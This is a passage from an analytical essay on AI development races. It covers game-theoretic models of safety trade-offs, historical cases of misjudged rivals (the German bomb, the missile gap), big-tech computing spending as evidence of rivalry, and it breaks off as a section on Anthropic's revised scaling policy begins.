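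| Beliefs about a true lead of 0.4 | Leader's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams are right | 0.50 | Leader | 50% |
| Leader thinks 0.2 | 0.25 | Leader | 75% |
| Leader thinks 0.6, follower knows the truth | 0.75 | Follower, at just under 0.35 | about 65% |
| Both think 0.6, and the follower stays back | 0.75 | Leader | 25% |

The result in the last row is fragile because at *s* = *D*/*e* the follower is indifferent between staying back and overtaking, so the model doesn't determine which it will do. In a later version of the model, described below, the follower chooses a safety level of (1 − *e*) times the leader's, which is just low enough to win if the leader takes any more care. In the last row, the follower's safety level would then be 0.15. Since the follower is actually closer than either team thinks, it would win by accident, and the risk would be 85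 per cent. The 75 per cent in the second row doesn't have this problem, because nothing the follower does can change it.

The two mistakes also affect the leader and the public differently. The leader can expect a payoff of 0.5 with correct beliefs, 0.25 if it underrates its lead, and only about 0.07 if it overrates its lead and the follower overtakes. Everyone else is worse off when the leader underrates its lead, because that brings the higher risk of disaster. Elon Musk wrote in 2016 that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, advice that can suit a company and still be bad for the public.

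Rival AI laboratories may be prone to both thinking they are ahead, because each can compare its own unreleased model with the other's released one, as an earlier section explained. Suppose the true leader thinks it is ahead by 0.6 and the follower thinks it is ahead by 0.1. They choose safety levels of 0.75 and 0.125 respectively. The follower wins, and the risk is about 88 per cent.

### Is it safer not to know?

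Armstrong and colleagues asked instead how the risk depends on what teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's.

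For two teams and an enmity of 0.8, their formulas give these risks:

| What teams know | Risk if *μ* = 1 | Risk if *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 0% |
| Only their own | 63% | 27% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 35% |

Complete ignorance is safest, which surprised the researchers. A team that knows nothing about its own strength can't tell when cutting corners would help. In 2013, the researchers thought AI research was close to this state, because organisations knew their staff and budgets but not how hard AI would be to build. That is harder to believe of companies that now test every model on the same benchmarks.

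Telling teams about each other's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too, so the danger comes from races in which all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is known, the danger comes from races in which the top two teams are close, which can easily happen even when both are strong. As *μ* grows, both kinds of race become rarer, but close races decline more slowly. Publishing everyone's capability therefore makes the race more dangerous at *μ* = 2, though it makes the race slightly safer at *μ* = 1.

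None of this shows that false beliefs are safe, because the ignorant teams in the model are well calibrated. They don't know how strong the rival is, but they know exactly which strengths are possible and how likely each one is. A laboratory that is wrongly sure its rival is six months behind is in quite a different position from one that knows it cannot tell.

### When the better team can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. Research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They modelled two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and gave the first state a probability of winning equal to

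exp(*m* *k*₁) / [exp(*m* *k*₁) + exp(*m* *k*₂)],

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores (capability minus safety) and *m* measures how decisive the race is. If *m* is 1, a state whose score is higher by 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time. If *m* is 5 it wins 62 per cent of the time, and if *m* is 50, more than 99 per cent. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' version.

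Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead is more likely to win, because a small sacrifice of safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness reduces the risk. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, publishing both states' capabilities lowered the risk when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, was below about 6 and raised it above that. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn they are close. The second effect is larger only when a small lead is nearly sure to win.

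Like the earlier model, this one includes no false beliefs, but we can add them in the same way. The next table repeats the example with a true lead of 0.4, an enmity of 0.8 and a follower that knows the truth and sees the leader's choice. The right-hand column is a calculation from Emery-Xu and colleagues' equations with *m* = 5.

| Leader's belief about its lead | Risk if the higher score always wins | Risk if *m* = 5 |
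|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 47% |
| 0.4 (correct) | 50% | 39% |
| 0.6 | about 65% | 30% |

Underrating the lead raises the risk in both columns, by 25 percentage points without luck and by 8 with it. Overrating the lead raises the risk without luck but lowers it with luck, because an overconfident leader then takes more care and still wins more often than not, and the follower has less reason to risk its own safety to overtake. So the claim that false alarm makes a race more dangerous is fairly robust, but whether complacency does too depends on how much luck affects the outcome.

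People can also be wrong about how decisive a race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk needlessly if it makes people think a small lead will decide the outcome. They also suggest a variation in which each state has its own view of *m*, the decisiveness of the race. A state that doesn't think a small lead will decide the outcome might still cut corners if it believes its rival thinks it will. Similarly, an executive who privately doubts that being first matters much could be drawn into a race by believing that another executive thinks it does.

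They also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests as well, both states take less care, because each state's precautions slow only itself but benefit both. The loser's beliefs also matter more, since a trailing laboratory that wrongly thinks it is about to catch up may do harm even if it never catches up.

### When the question is whether to race at all

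The models so far assume that everyone is racing. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, models the decision to speed up. Two countries each choose a baseline or accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, they have an equal chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by the same amount, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

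A country that accelerates alone increases its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The outcome depends on whether this gain exceeds the shared cost.

If *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3 (numbers chosen here for illustration), the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the shared loss is 10, each country does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A country's belief about its rival's plans makes no difference here, because the country would accelerate either way.

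If the shared cost is 25, the expected payoffs, with the first country's listed first, are:

| | Second country: baseline | Second country: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| First country: baseline | 60, 60 | 19, 51 |
| First country: accelerated | 51, 19 | 35, 35 |

Each country now wants to do whatever the other does, as in the stag hunt that Graylin used to describe the United States and China. Either restraint or racing is stable if both countries expect it. With these numbers, a country should accelerate if it thinks its rival is more than 36 per cent likely to do so. Suppose that the true chance is 10 per cent but the country's leaders think it is 50 per cent. They accelerate, and when the rival sees this, it has good reason to accelerate too. This is another example of enactment, this time between states, and the leaders will probably conclude that they were right all along.

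Beliefs about a rival's intentions therefore matter most when the danger is large compared with the prize, so a mistaken belief does the most damage when both sides have the best reason to hold back.

Abraham and colleagues assumed that both countries see the benefits and risks in the same way, so their model leaves out mistakes of this kind. They list differing perceptions among its limitations. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives a reason to think that this limitation is serious. It argues that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other, and that perceptions differ even between the officials and scientists of a single government.

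In theory, if the countries choose again every year until somebody builds AGI, they can keep to the baseline under a threat that if either accelerates, both will do so for good. Abraham and colleagues show that this can work when AGI is unlikely in any given year and a steady pace brings large benefits in the meantime. They add that the countries need some way to detect cheating. But because the punishment is permanent, it would be enough for one country to wrongly conclude in a single year that its rival has accelerated for the cooperation to end for good.

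### Racing in a game that isn't a race

People can also be right about their rivals but wrong about whether racing benefits them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can be going fast without being in a situation where going fast serves even their selfish interests. Grace imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are certainly playing chess, but their strategy is a mistake because chess can't win them a prize.

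The other image in Grace's essay is of several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and a city learns nothing about what is inside from seeing its neighbours pull hard.

In RAND's terms, this would be a mistake about the shared cost. Leaders who put it at 10 when it is actually 25 think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where restraint is hopeless. In fact, both sides could hold back and neither would want to defect. Grace argues that people use the idea of a race to justify imposing heavy burdens on others and giving up on coordination, since they assume their rivals are committed to winning. Both justifications hold only if the incentives are those of a race.

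Grace claims only that AI is not clearly a race. One objection is that a rival could wrongly believe it is in a race and speed up, which would change everybody else's position. In the table above, a country whose rival has accelerated gets 35 by accelerating and 19 by holding back. A sensible government could therefore end up racing because of its rival's mistake.

But that depends on the assumption in RAND's model that one reckless country does all the damage, so a second one makes things no worse. In the wooden horse story, each city's own horse endangers it. If a second country's acceleration added more than 16 to the shared cost, holding back would be better even against a racing rival. For AI, the question is whether a second careless developer adds much to the danger created by the first. If the main fear is that some system somewhere escapes control, each additional careless project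 is presumably another chance for that to happen, which supports Grace's view. If the first system would decide everything, the second adds little danger.

### Which assumptions carry these results?

The most important assumption is that precautions slow a developer down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every unit of safety lowers the developer's score by one unit, and Emery-Xu and colleagues kept this rule. A commenter on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page objected that developers may need to be safe, in some respects, for their systems to work in the real world. For example, a coding agent that deletes its customers' files will not sell. To the extent that safety and performance go together, a leader that underrates its lead has no reason to skimp on safety, and the 75 per cent in the example disappears. The assumption is more plausible for long tests before a release than for the reliability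 that customers notice.

The models also assume that a team decides how careful to be based on how far ahead or behind it thinks it is. A company might instead set its precautions by policy, law or habit. A false belief about a rival would then change its marketing but not its testing. A later section covers whether AI developers do adjust their safety commitments in response to perceived gaps.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. In that model, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the technology unless it catches up. A leader facing such a laggard could overestimate its lead without being overtaken by a reckless rival.

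By contrast, the exact numbers chosen for enmity and the lead matter little. Since the leader's safety is *D*/*e*, a leader that thinks its lead is half its true length will take half as much care at any level of enmity, unless the lead is so long that the cap of 1 applies.

### The fear of a German atomic bomb

Historians can now compare what people in some past races, such as the race for the atomic bomb, believed about their rivals with what those rivals were doing. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leó Szilárd, two physicists who had fled Europe, wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American programme. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941. It became the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 per cent of American national income in its peak year.

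According to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), Germany decided against a comparable programme in June 1942. Its officials and physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the materials and workers were needed for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German side, also could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

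This case can be measured only in dates, because there is no count of German bombs to compare with an estimate. For almost three years, from June 1942 until Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans were racing against a bomb project that Germany had chosen not to pursue.

Many of the Americans feared they were behind, which goes further than underrating a lead. In the model, under the follower's rule given earlier, a team that is ahead by 0.4 but thinks it trails by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.1. It wins easily, but with a 90 per cent risk of disaster instead of 50 per cent.

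There is some evidence that fear of Germany did affect safety. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, shared Heisenberg's worry about the atmosphere and, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that the danger was very unlikely, but some remained worried until the first test in July 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the government preferred speed partly because it was uncertain about German progress.

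The theory fits less well with what happened after the belief was corrected. In the autumn of 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb programme to deter, and he resigned. Belfield, relying on a book by the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, writes that no other scientist on the project resigned, and that officials threatened to deport Rotblat to stop him from giving his reasons. If the German threat had been the only cause of the hurry, the project should have slowed once the threat had gone. But the United States was still at war with Japan, and by then thousands of people had spent years on the work.

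In 1947, *Newsweek* quoted Einstein as saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". He could not have known this when he signed the letter, because Germany had not yet made its decision. As Belfield accepts, the scientists' fear in 1939 was reasonable given what they knew. By the test for blind spots proposed earlier, the mistake came later, when evidence about the German programme was obtainable but hardly anyone changed course because of it.

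### The missile gap

The other case, the supposed "missile gap" between the United States and the Soviet Union, has better data. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Six weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American politicians began to speak of a missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour, and US intelligence agencies estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would soon have ready to fire. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection published by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), reprints an internal history that compares the estimates of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

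| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Intelligence agencies' estimate | Air Force's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' estimates of the Soviet missile force for mid-1961 were too high by a factor of at least 35. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the American force that year at 40 missiles, so the gap was ten to one in favour of the United States.

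Part of the explanation is that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, falsely boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind and give up, but the Americans sped up instead.

The Americans also deceived themselves. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the missile estimate to an earlier scare about bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to strike a long list of American targets, calculated that this would take about 500 bombers, and predicted roughly that many. CIA economists then studied the numbers painted on the tails of Soviet aircraft. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none in between, and inferred that the factory was making bombers in batches of five instead of ten.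 Output was about half what the Air Force believed.

That might have led people to question whether the Soviet Union was preparing such an attack. But Sputnik was launched during the argument, and the next official estimate predicted 500 missiles by the end of 1962. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts had in effect replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. The belief about Soviet intentions persisted even though the evidence for it was gone.

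The estimates also followed the interests of the people who made them. The Air Force, which would get the money for American missiles and bombers, usually gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. Although the agencies had access to much the same evidence, their June 1961 estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union had ranged from "a few" (the Army and Navy) to at least 120 (the Air Force).

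Better evidence corrected the estimate of Soviet missile launchers. The CIA's first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all of the agency's U-2 spy plane flights combined. In 1961, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, told the CIA that the missile gap was a hoax. On 6 September 1961, a memo published by the State Department called the main June estimate of 50 to 100 launchers "probably too high". Two weeks later, a new estimate, reprinted in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the figure to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force dissented and put it at about 50. The same document predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, a range that includes the 91 the Soviet Union had.

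Belfield, following Ellsberg, dates the discovery to June 1961 and says the estimate was exactly four missiles. The declassified documents show a slower correction, with the agencies' estimates still too high in September.

The false alarm was expensive. According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. This buildup may also have helped create the threat it was meant to answer. An earlier *National Intelligence Estimate* from the State Department observed that Soviet plans after 1961 would depend substantially on the forces the United States built.

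However, the build-up continued after the alarm ended. The United States had 40 ICBMs in 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965, so nearly all entered service after the government knew it was ahead. Many had presumably been ordered earlier, and the estimates still predicted Soviet growth. Even so, a false belief that explains why a programme began may not explain why it continued. By 1961, the companies building the missiles and the officers commanding them had their own reasons to carry on.

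The missile gap is also an imperfect test of the models. They describe a race to be first with one invention, in which a developer trades safety for speed. The superpowers were instead building more of a weapon both already had, and the main danger was war rather than a failed weapons test. The case is good evidence that a government can badly misjudge a rival and spend heavily as a result, but it offers little evidence about whether engineers skipped precautions.

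Both cases are famous because the fear turned out to be wrong. American officials have also underestimated their rival. They expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949, four years after the war. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a low priority, partly because the government had underestimated Soviet progress. Belfield, whose article was meant as a cautionary tale, replied to critics that he had not tried to establish which error is more common. Nobody seems to have counted, and a fair count would also have to include races in which both sides judged each other about right, which cause fewer scandals and are written about less.

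## Does spending on computing show developers reacting to one another?

False beliefs about Soviet missiles led to spending that historians could later add up. AI developers' spending on computing is also useful evidence of what they believe. An executive can exaggerate a fear of rivals in a memo or an interview at almost no cost, but would hardly spend $100 billion to support the exaggeration. However, a large purchase shows only that a company expected it to be worthwhile. The company may have been thinking about its rivals, its customers or the models it hoped to train.

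### What the companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. For 2026, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Together that is up to $740 billion, 80 per cent more than in 2025. SpaceX plans to spend up to $88 billion. Most of the money goes on data centres and chips, though Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets. In the third quarter of 2026, all of these companies except Microsoft had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in.

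They have also signed contracts for later years. At the end of October, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments by the four companies and Oracle, according to 凤凰网. Alphabet had committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta had committed over $800 billion, almost half of it for data centre leases that had not yet started, some lasting 30 years. The count is rough because it includes some consumer hardware and content licences but leaves out existing leases and debt. Morgan Stanley reached a similar total in August for a different group of seven companies, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026).

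According to Parekh, Anthropic's registration statement lists about $800 billion of computing commitments, including about $161 billion for five-year leases of systems that run on Google's chips. The total is about 12 times Anthropic's annualised revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Adding it to the cloud companies' spending would count some computers twice, because Amazon and Google build data centres partly to fulfil these contracts.

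Executives at Alphabet and Meta have said they would rather build too much computing capacity than too little. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". *Big Tech Is Spending More Than Ever on AI* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying in October 2025 that it was right to "aggressively front load building capacity" so that Meta would be ready for the most optimistic case. In the worst case, he said, Meta would build more slowly for a while as it grew into the capacity it already had.

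Neither remark mentions a rival. A company that builds too little computing capacity might lose customers to a competitor, but it might also have to turn customers away or end up with a worse model.

### Three explanations

The companies may be reacting to one another, may have more demand than they can serve, or may all believe that more computing produces much better and more profitable AI. Each explanation leads to different expectations.

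| Explanation | When a company raises its plans | What it does with spare capacity | What it does after a rival cuts back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to rivals | Soon after a rival's unexpected increase | Keeps building, and keeps its chips away from rivals | Relaxes, or presses its advantage |
| Demand exceeds capacity | When its own orders outgrow its data centres | Stops building until customers fill it | Builds more to serve the rival's customers |
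| Shared belief in scale | At the same time as everyone else, after the same news | Keeps building, and trains larger models | Nothing, unless the cut reveals bad news about scaling |

These explanations can all be partly true, and a single company may have all three motives.

### Did announcements follow announcements?

In late January 2026, Meta said it would spend up to $135 billion that year. On 4 February, Alphabet announced nearly $185 billion, and the next day Amazon announced $200 billion, well above Wall Street's estimates, Fortune reported. An analyst quoted in the same article called it "a game of leapfrog".

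The order of these announcements is poor evidence of a reaction. Companies set the dates of their results weeks ahead, and Amazon cannot have planned and approved a $200 billion programme overnight. The three companies' ranking was also unchanged from the first half of 2025, according to figures in News Sniffer's *Big tech has spent $155bn on AI this year*. Microsoft is missing from the table because its financial year ends in June, which makes its plans harder to compare.

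| Company | Spent, January to June 2025 | Plan for 2026, early February | Plan for 2026, late October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $55.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | nearly $40 billion | nearly $185 billion | up to $205 billion |
| Meta | $30.7 billion | up to $135 billion | up to $145 billion |

Alphabet and Meta narrowed the gap with Amazon. Their February spending plans were more than double their annualized spending in early 2025, while Amazon's plan was 1.8 times its own. The two companies may have been trying to catch up, but the figures would look the same if their own needs had grown faster.

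The following quarters are a fairer test because rivals had had time to respond. Amazon's February figure surprised investors, so it presumably surprised some competitors too. At that point the four companies planned to spend about $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). By July, the total was $724 billion according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026) and $745 billion according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*.

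Spending plans rose after the surprise, as they would if companies were reacting to rivals. But Alphabet also had its own reason to build, since it reported in July that its cloud revenue had grown by 82 per cent. Between February and October, the three companies in the table raised their plans by similar proportions, all between 7 and 11 per cent, which looks more like the effect of a common cause than of companies reacting to one another. That cause could even have been higher chip prices, which would raise every company's spending without any of them buying more chips.

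The total barely changed between July and late October, when companies had already spent or promised most of the year's money. Long-term contracts are a better record of new decisions. In July, Alphabet's commitments stood at about $900 billion and Meta's at about $700 billion, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. Each had added roughly $100 billion by the end of October, but quarterly figures can't show which company moved first.

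Over a longer period, the most obvious pattern is that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all began to raise their capital spending sharply in 2023, just after ChatGPT came out (*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, 2026). A shared belief would explain this well, since all four companies received the same news at once. But ChatGPT's release was news about both a technology and a rival, so we cannot tell from the timing which of the two they responded to.

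### Companies with capacity to spare, and companies that cut back

The same study identified Apple as an exception, with no comparable increase. This fits the explanation that demand from cloud customers drives spending, because Apple did not rent out computing on any significant scale in 2025. But Meta did not either, and it nearly doubled its capital spending that year to $72 billion, so cloud demand cannot account for Meta's spending. Rivalry and a belief in scale are likelier reasons, since Meta was trying to build frontier models and Apple was much less committed to doing so.

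In October 2025, Zuckerberg described Meta's advertising business and platforms as "compute-starved" because Meta was giving more of its computing to AI research. That kind of shortage depends on how much research a company thinks it must do, which may depend on what its rivals are doing.

SpaceX rented spare chips to Anthropic, one of its named competitors. A company whose main aim was to beat Anthropic would probably have kept them. Yet SpaceX plans to spend up to $88 billion in 2026, although the division that includes xAI and X had revenue of only $818 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*. Demand from its own customers makes that spending hard to explain, but demand from other companies that could rent its spare chips is also a reason to keep building.

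A data centre can stand empty even if its owner did not build too much. Two in Silicon Valley stood idle because the local utilities could not connect them to the grid, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*.

The best test would be how companies respond when a rival cuts spending, but none of the big four lowered its total in the sequence above. The closest case came in early 2025, when analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had walked away from several data centre projects in the United States and Europe, and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. If Google and Meta had been building mainly to keep up with Microsoft, they might have slowed down when it pulled back. Taking over the capacity is more consistent with wanting more sites and power when both are scarce. But Microsoft's overall spending kept rising, so its rivals may not have seen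 this as a retreat.

### When the customers are racing too

There is good evidence that demand is real. Pichai told analysts that Google was working in "a tight supply environment" and that new investment would take time to have an effect, as Barron's reported in *AI Investment Is Already Huge. Google, Trump Show Much More Is Coming*. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Its revenue grew much faster than its computing costs, as we would expect of a company struggling to serve its customers.

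But the demand that reaches the cloud companies may come partly from rivalry between AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion of orders that the largest cloud companies have yet to fulfil, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, an article on an engineers' blog. When Amazon builds a data centre for Anthropic, it is serving a customer. Anthropic may have placed the order partly to serve its own customers and partly to stay ahead of OpenAI, but Amazon's accounts would record it as demand whatever the reason.

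Anthropic's filing suggests that both motives matter. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company will need more computing than it has ordered, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to improve AI. Such research uses a lot of chips but brings in no immediate revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but revenue would still more than quadruple in a year at that rate, so the slowdown does not indicate that the company had ordered more computing than its customers could use.

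### Bidding for researchers

Pay is a second measure of what developers believe about one another. In one respect it is a better measure than spending on computing, because a company can order chips without thinking about any particular competitor, while an offer to a rival's researcher is clearly aimed at that rival, which can respond within days.

In the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg was offering leading AI researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Deccan Chronicle. WIRED reported that in late June, after Meta had hired several people from OpenAI, Mark Chen told OpenAI's staff that the company was "recalibrating comp". OpenAI had responded similarly to news of DeepMind's counteroffers in 2015.

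OpenAI's response is clearer evidence of a reaction than anything in the capital spending figures, because we know what Meta did, what OpenAI's leaders thought of it and how soon they acted. Meta's original offers are more ambiguous. A company would also pay a few people enormous sums if it simply believed they could make a very large difference.

Pay packages for AI researchers are small next to the cost of data centres. Ten packages of $300 million each would come to $3 billion, about 4 per cent of Meta's capital spending in 2025. Developers evidently react to one another when they set pay, but it doesn't follow that they set their computing budgets in the same way.

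### What economists have estimated

No published econometric study seems to measure how much one developer's spending changes in response to another's. The closest work is a model in *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. The model treats AI companies as contestants for a few dominant positions, with numbers chosen to match company accounts and published deals. Compared with what would be best for society, companies invest about 1.5 times as much in the main version and about three times as much when demand responds less to price.

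If the main version of the model is right, a third of the spending is excess, or about $250 billion of the four companies' plans for 2026. But the model assumes that companies are in a contest, so its results cannot be evidence that they are in one. Excess here means spending above the level that is best for society, which may differ from what the companies would have spent without rivals.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses estimates of how customers choose between models to calculate that a developer with 27 per cent of the market would see its share rise to 46 per cent if it moved slightly ahead of evenly matched rivals, and drop to 14 per cent if it fell behind by the same distance. The possible gain of 19 percentage points is larger than the possible loss of 13, so a developer whose rivals are keeping pace has reason to gamble on getting ahead.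 That is a plausible motive for heavy spending, but the paper acknowledges that its accounting cannot separate rivals' progress from the leader's response to them.

### Would overcapacity prove that companies had ignored one another?

Zajac and Bazerman suggested that industries build too much because managers neglect their rivals' decisions, but in a simple contest, companies can build too much even when they predict those decisions perfectly.

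Suppose that five companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each wins a share equal to its share of total spending. If one company spends *x* and the others together spend *X*, its profit in billions of dollars is

100 × *x*/(*x* + *X*) − *x*,

which is highest when *x* = √(100*X*) − *X*. If all five predict one another correctly, each spends $16 billion and makes a profit of $4 billion. Together they have spent $80 billion to divide a market that would have been just as large, and divided in the same way, if each had spent $1 billion.

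Now suppose each company expects the other four to spend $40 billion in total, less than half of what they will actually spend. Each company then spends about $23 billion, for a total of $116 billion, and loses about $3 billion. Underestimating rivals makes every company lose money, but most of the waste would occur even if they predicted each other's spending correctly. Half-empty data centres would therefore be weak evidence that companies had underestimated their rivals.

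The same formula makes it harder to test for competition by looking at what companies do after a rival cuts back. If the other four companies cut their combined spending from $64 billion to $50 billion, the fifth would do best to raise its own from $16 billion to about $21 billion. Google and Meta may therefore have been competing after all when they took over the capacity Microsoft had abandoned.

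Executives know that their rivals are building, but they may neglect what those rivals will do if demand disappoints. Zuckerberg's plan to slow down and grow into spare capacity would work fairly well if only Meta had overbuilt, since it could rent out the surplus in the meantime. But if every company had overbuilt, they would all be seeking tenants at once and rents would fall. Zuckerberg may have considered this, but his remark was only about Meta's own decisions.

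Waiting is also expensive. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the cloud companies' spending as "partly defensive" and gives a formula for the yearly revenue needed to justify it: the purchase price divided by the equipment's useful life, plus running costs, plus the cost of capital. Equipment that costs $100 billion and lasts five years, with running costs of $10 billion a year and a 10 per cent cost of capital, has to bring in $20 billion + $10 billion + $10 billion = $40 billion a year. If it stands idle for the first two years, the owner has only three years to recover the price and needs about $53 billion a year.

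### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before. The Bank put these companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, and said these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

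A year earlier, the Bank's governor had been more reassuring. He said that AI companies, unlike those of the dotcom boom, had positive cash flows, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. By the third quarter of 2026, most of the biggest spenders no longer had positive cash flows.

The industry had largely answered the report before it came out. In late October, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts that the company expected to keep investing heavily. Oracle forecast that its free cash flow would be positive again by 2028, and planned to have suppliers and customers pay more of the early costs. David Eiswert of the investment firm T. Rowe Price argued that "aggressive investment remains the dominant strategy regardless of competitor behavior", because a company that holds back could lose its place in the next generation of computing.

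Eiswert's argument explains why each company keeps spending, but it doesn't answer the Bank, since it would also hold in a prisoner's dilemma. If heavy spending is best regardless of what competitors do, no company needs to respond to another's announcement. Rivalry could then permanently raise every company's budget without being detectable in the timing of their spending.

### How much of the spending is due to rivalry?

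Rivalry very probably explains some of the spending, but nobody can reliably say what percentage on present evidence. The case is strongest for Meta, which had few outside customers for its computing and was bidding for its competitors' staff. It is weaker for Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud business, whose customer orders could justify much of what they are building. But about half of those orders come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and an unknown share of that half exists because the two companies are trying to outdo each other. The BIS figure of a third is a reasonable guess mainly for someone who already accepts that AI is a contest with few winners.

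Hardly any evidence shows that companies respond to one another's announcements quarter by quarter. Testing this would require an event that changed one company's spending for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a utility refusing to connect its data centres. If its rivals then revised their plans even though their own orders had not changed, they would have been reacting to that company.

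## Do developers relax safety commitments because they think a rival is close?

Safety policies are better evidence of AI developers' motives than capital spending figures, because several developers say in their policies how a competitor's behaviour could change the precautions they take. In February 2026, Anthropic also rewrote its policy and gave competition as a main reason.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

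Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed levels of AI capability and the precautions each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the precautions in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a blog post from the research organisation GovAI.

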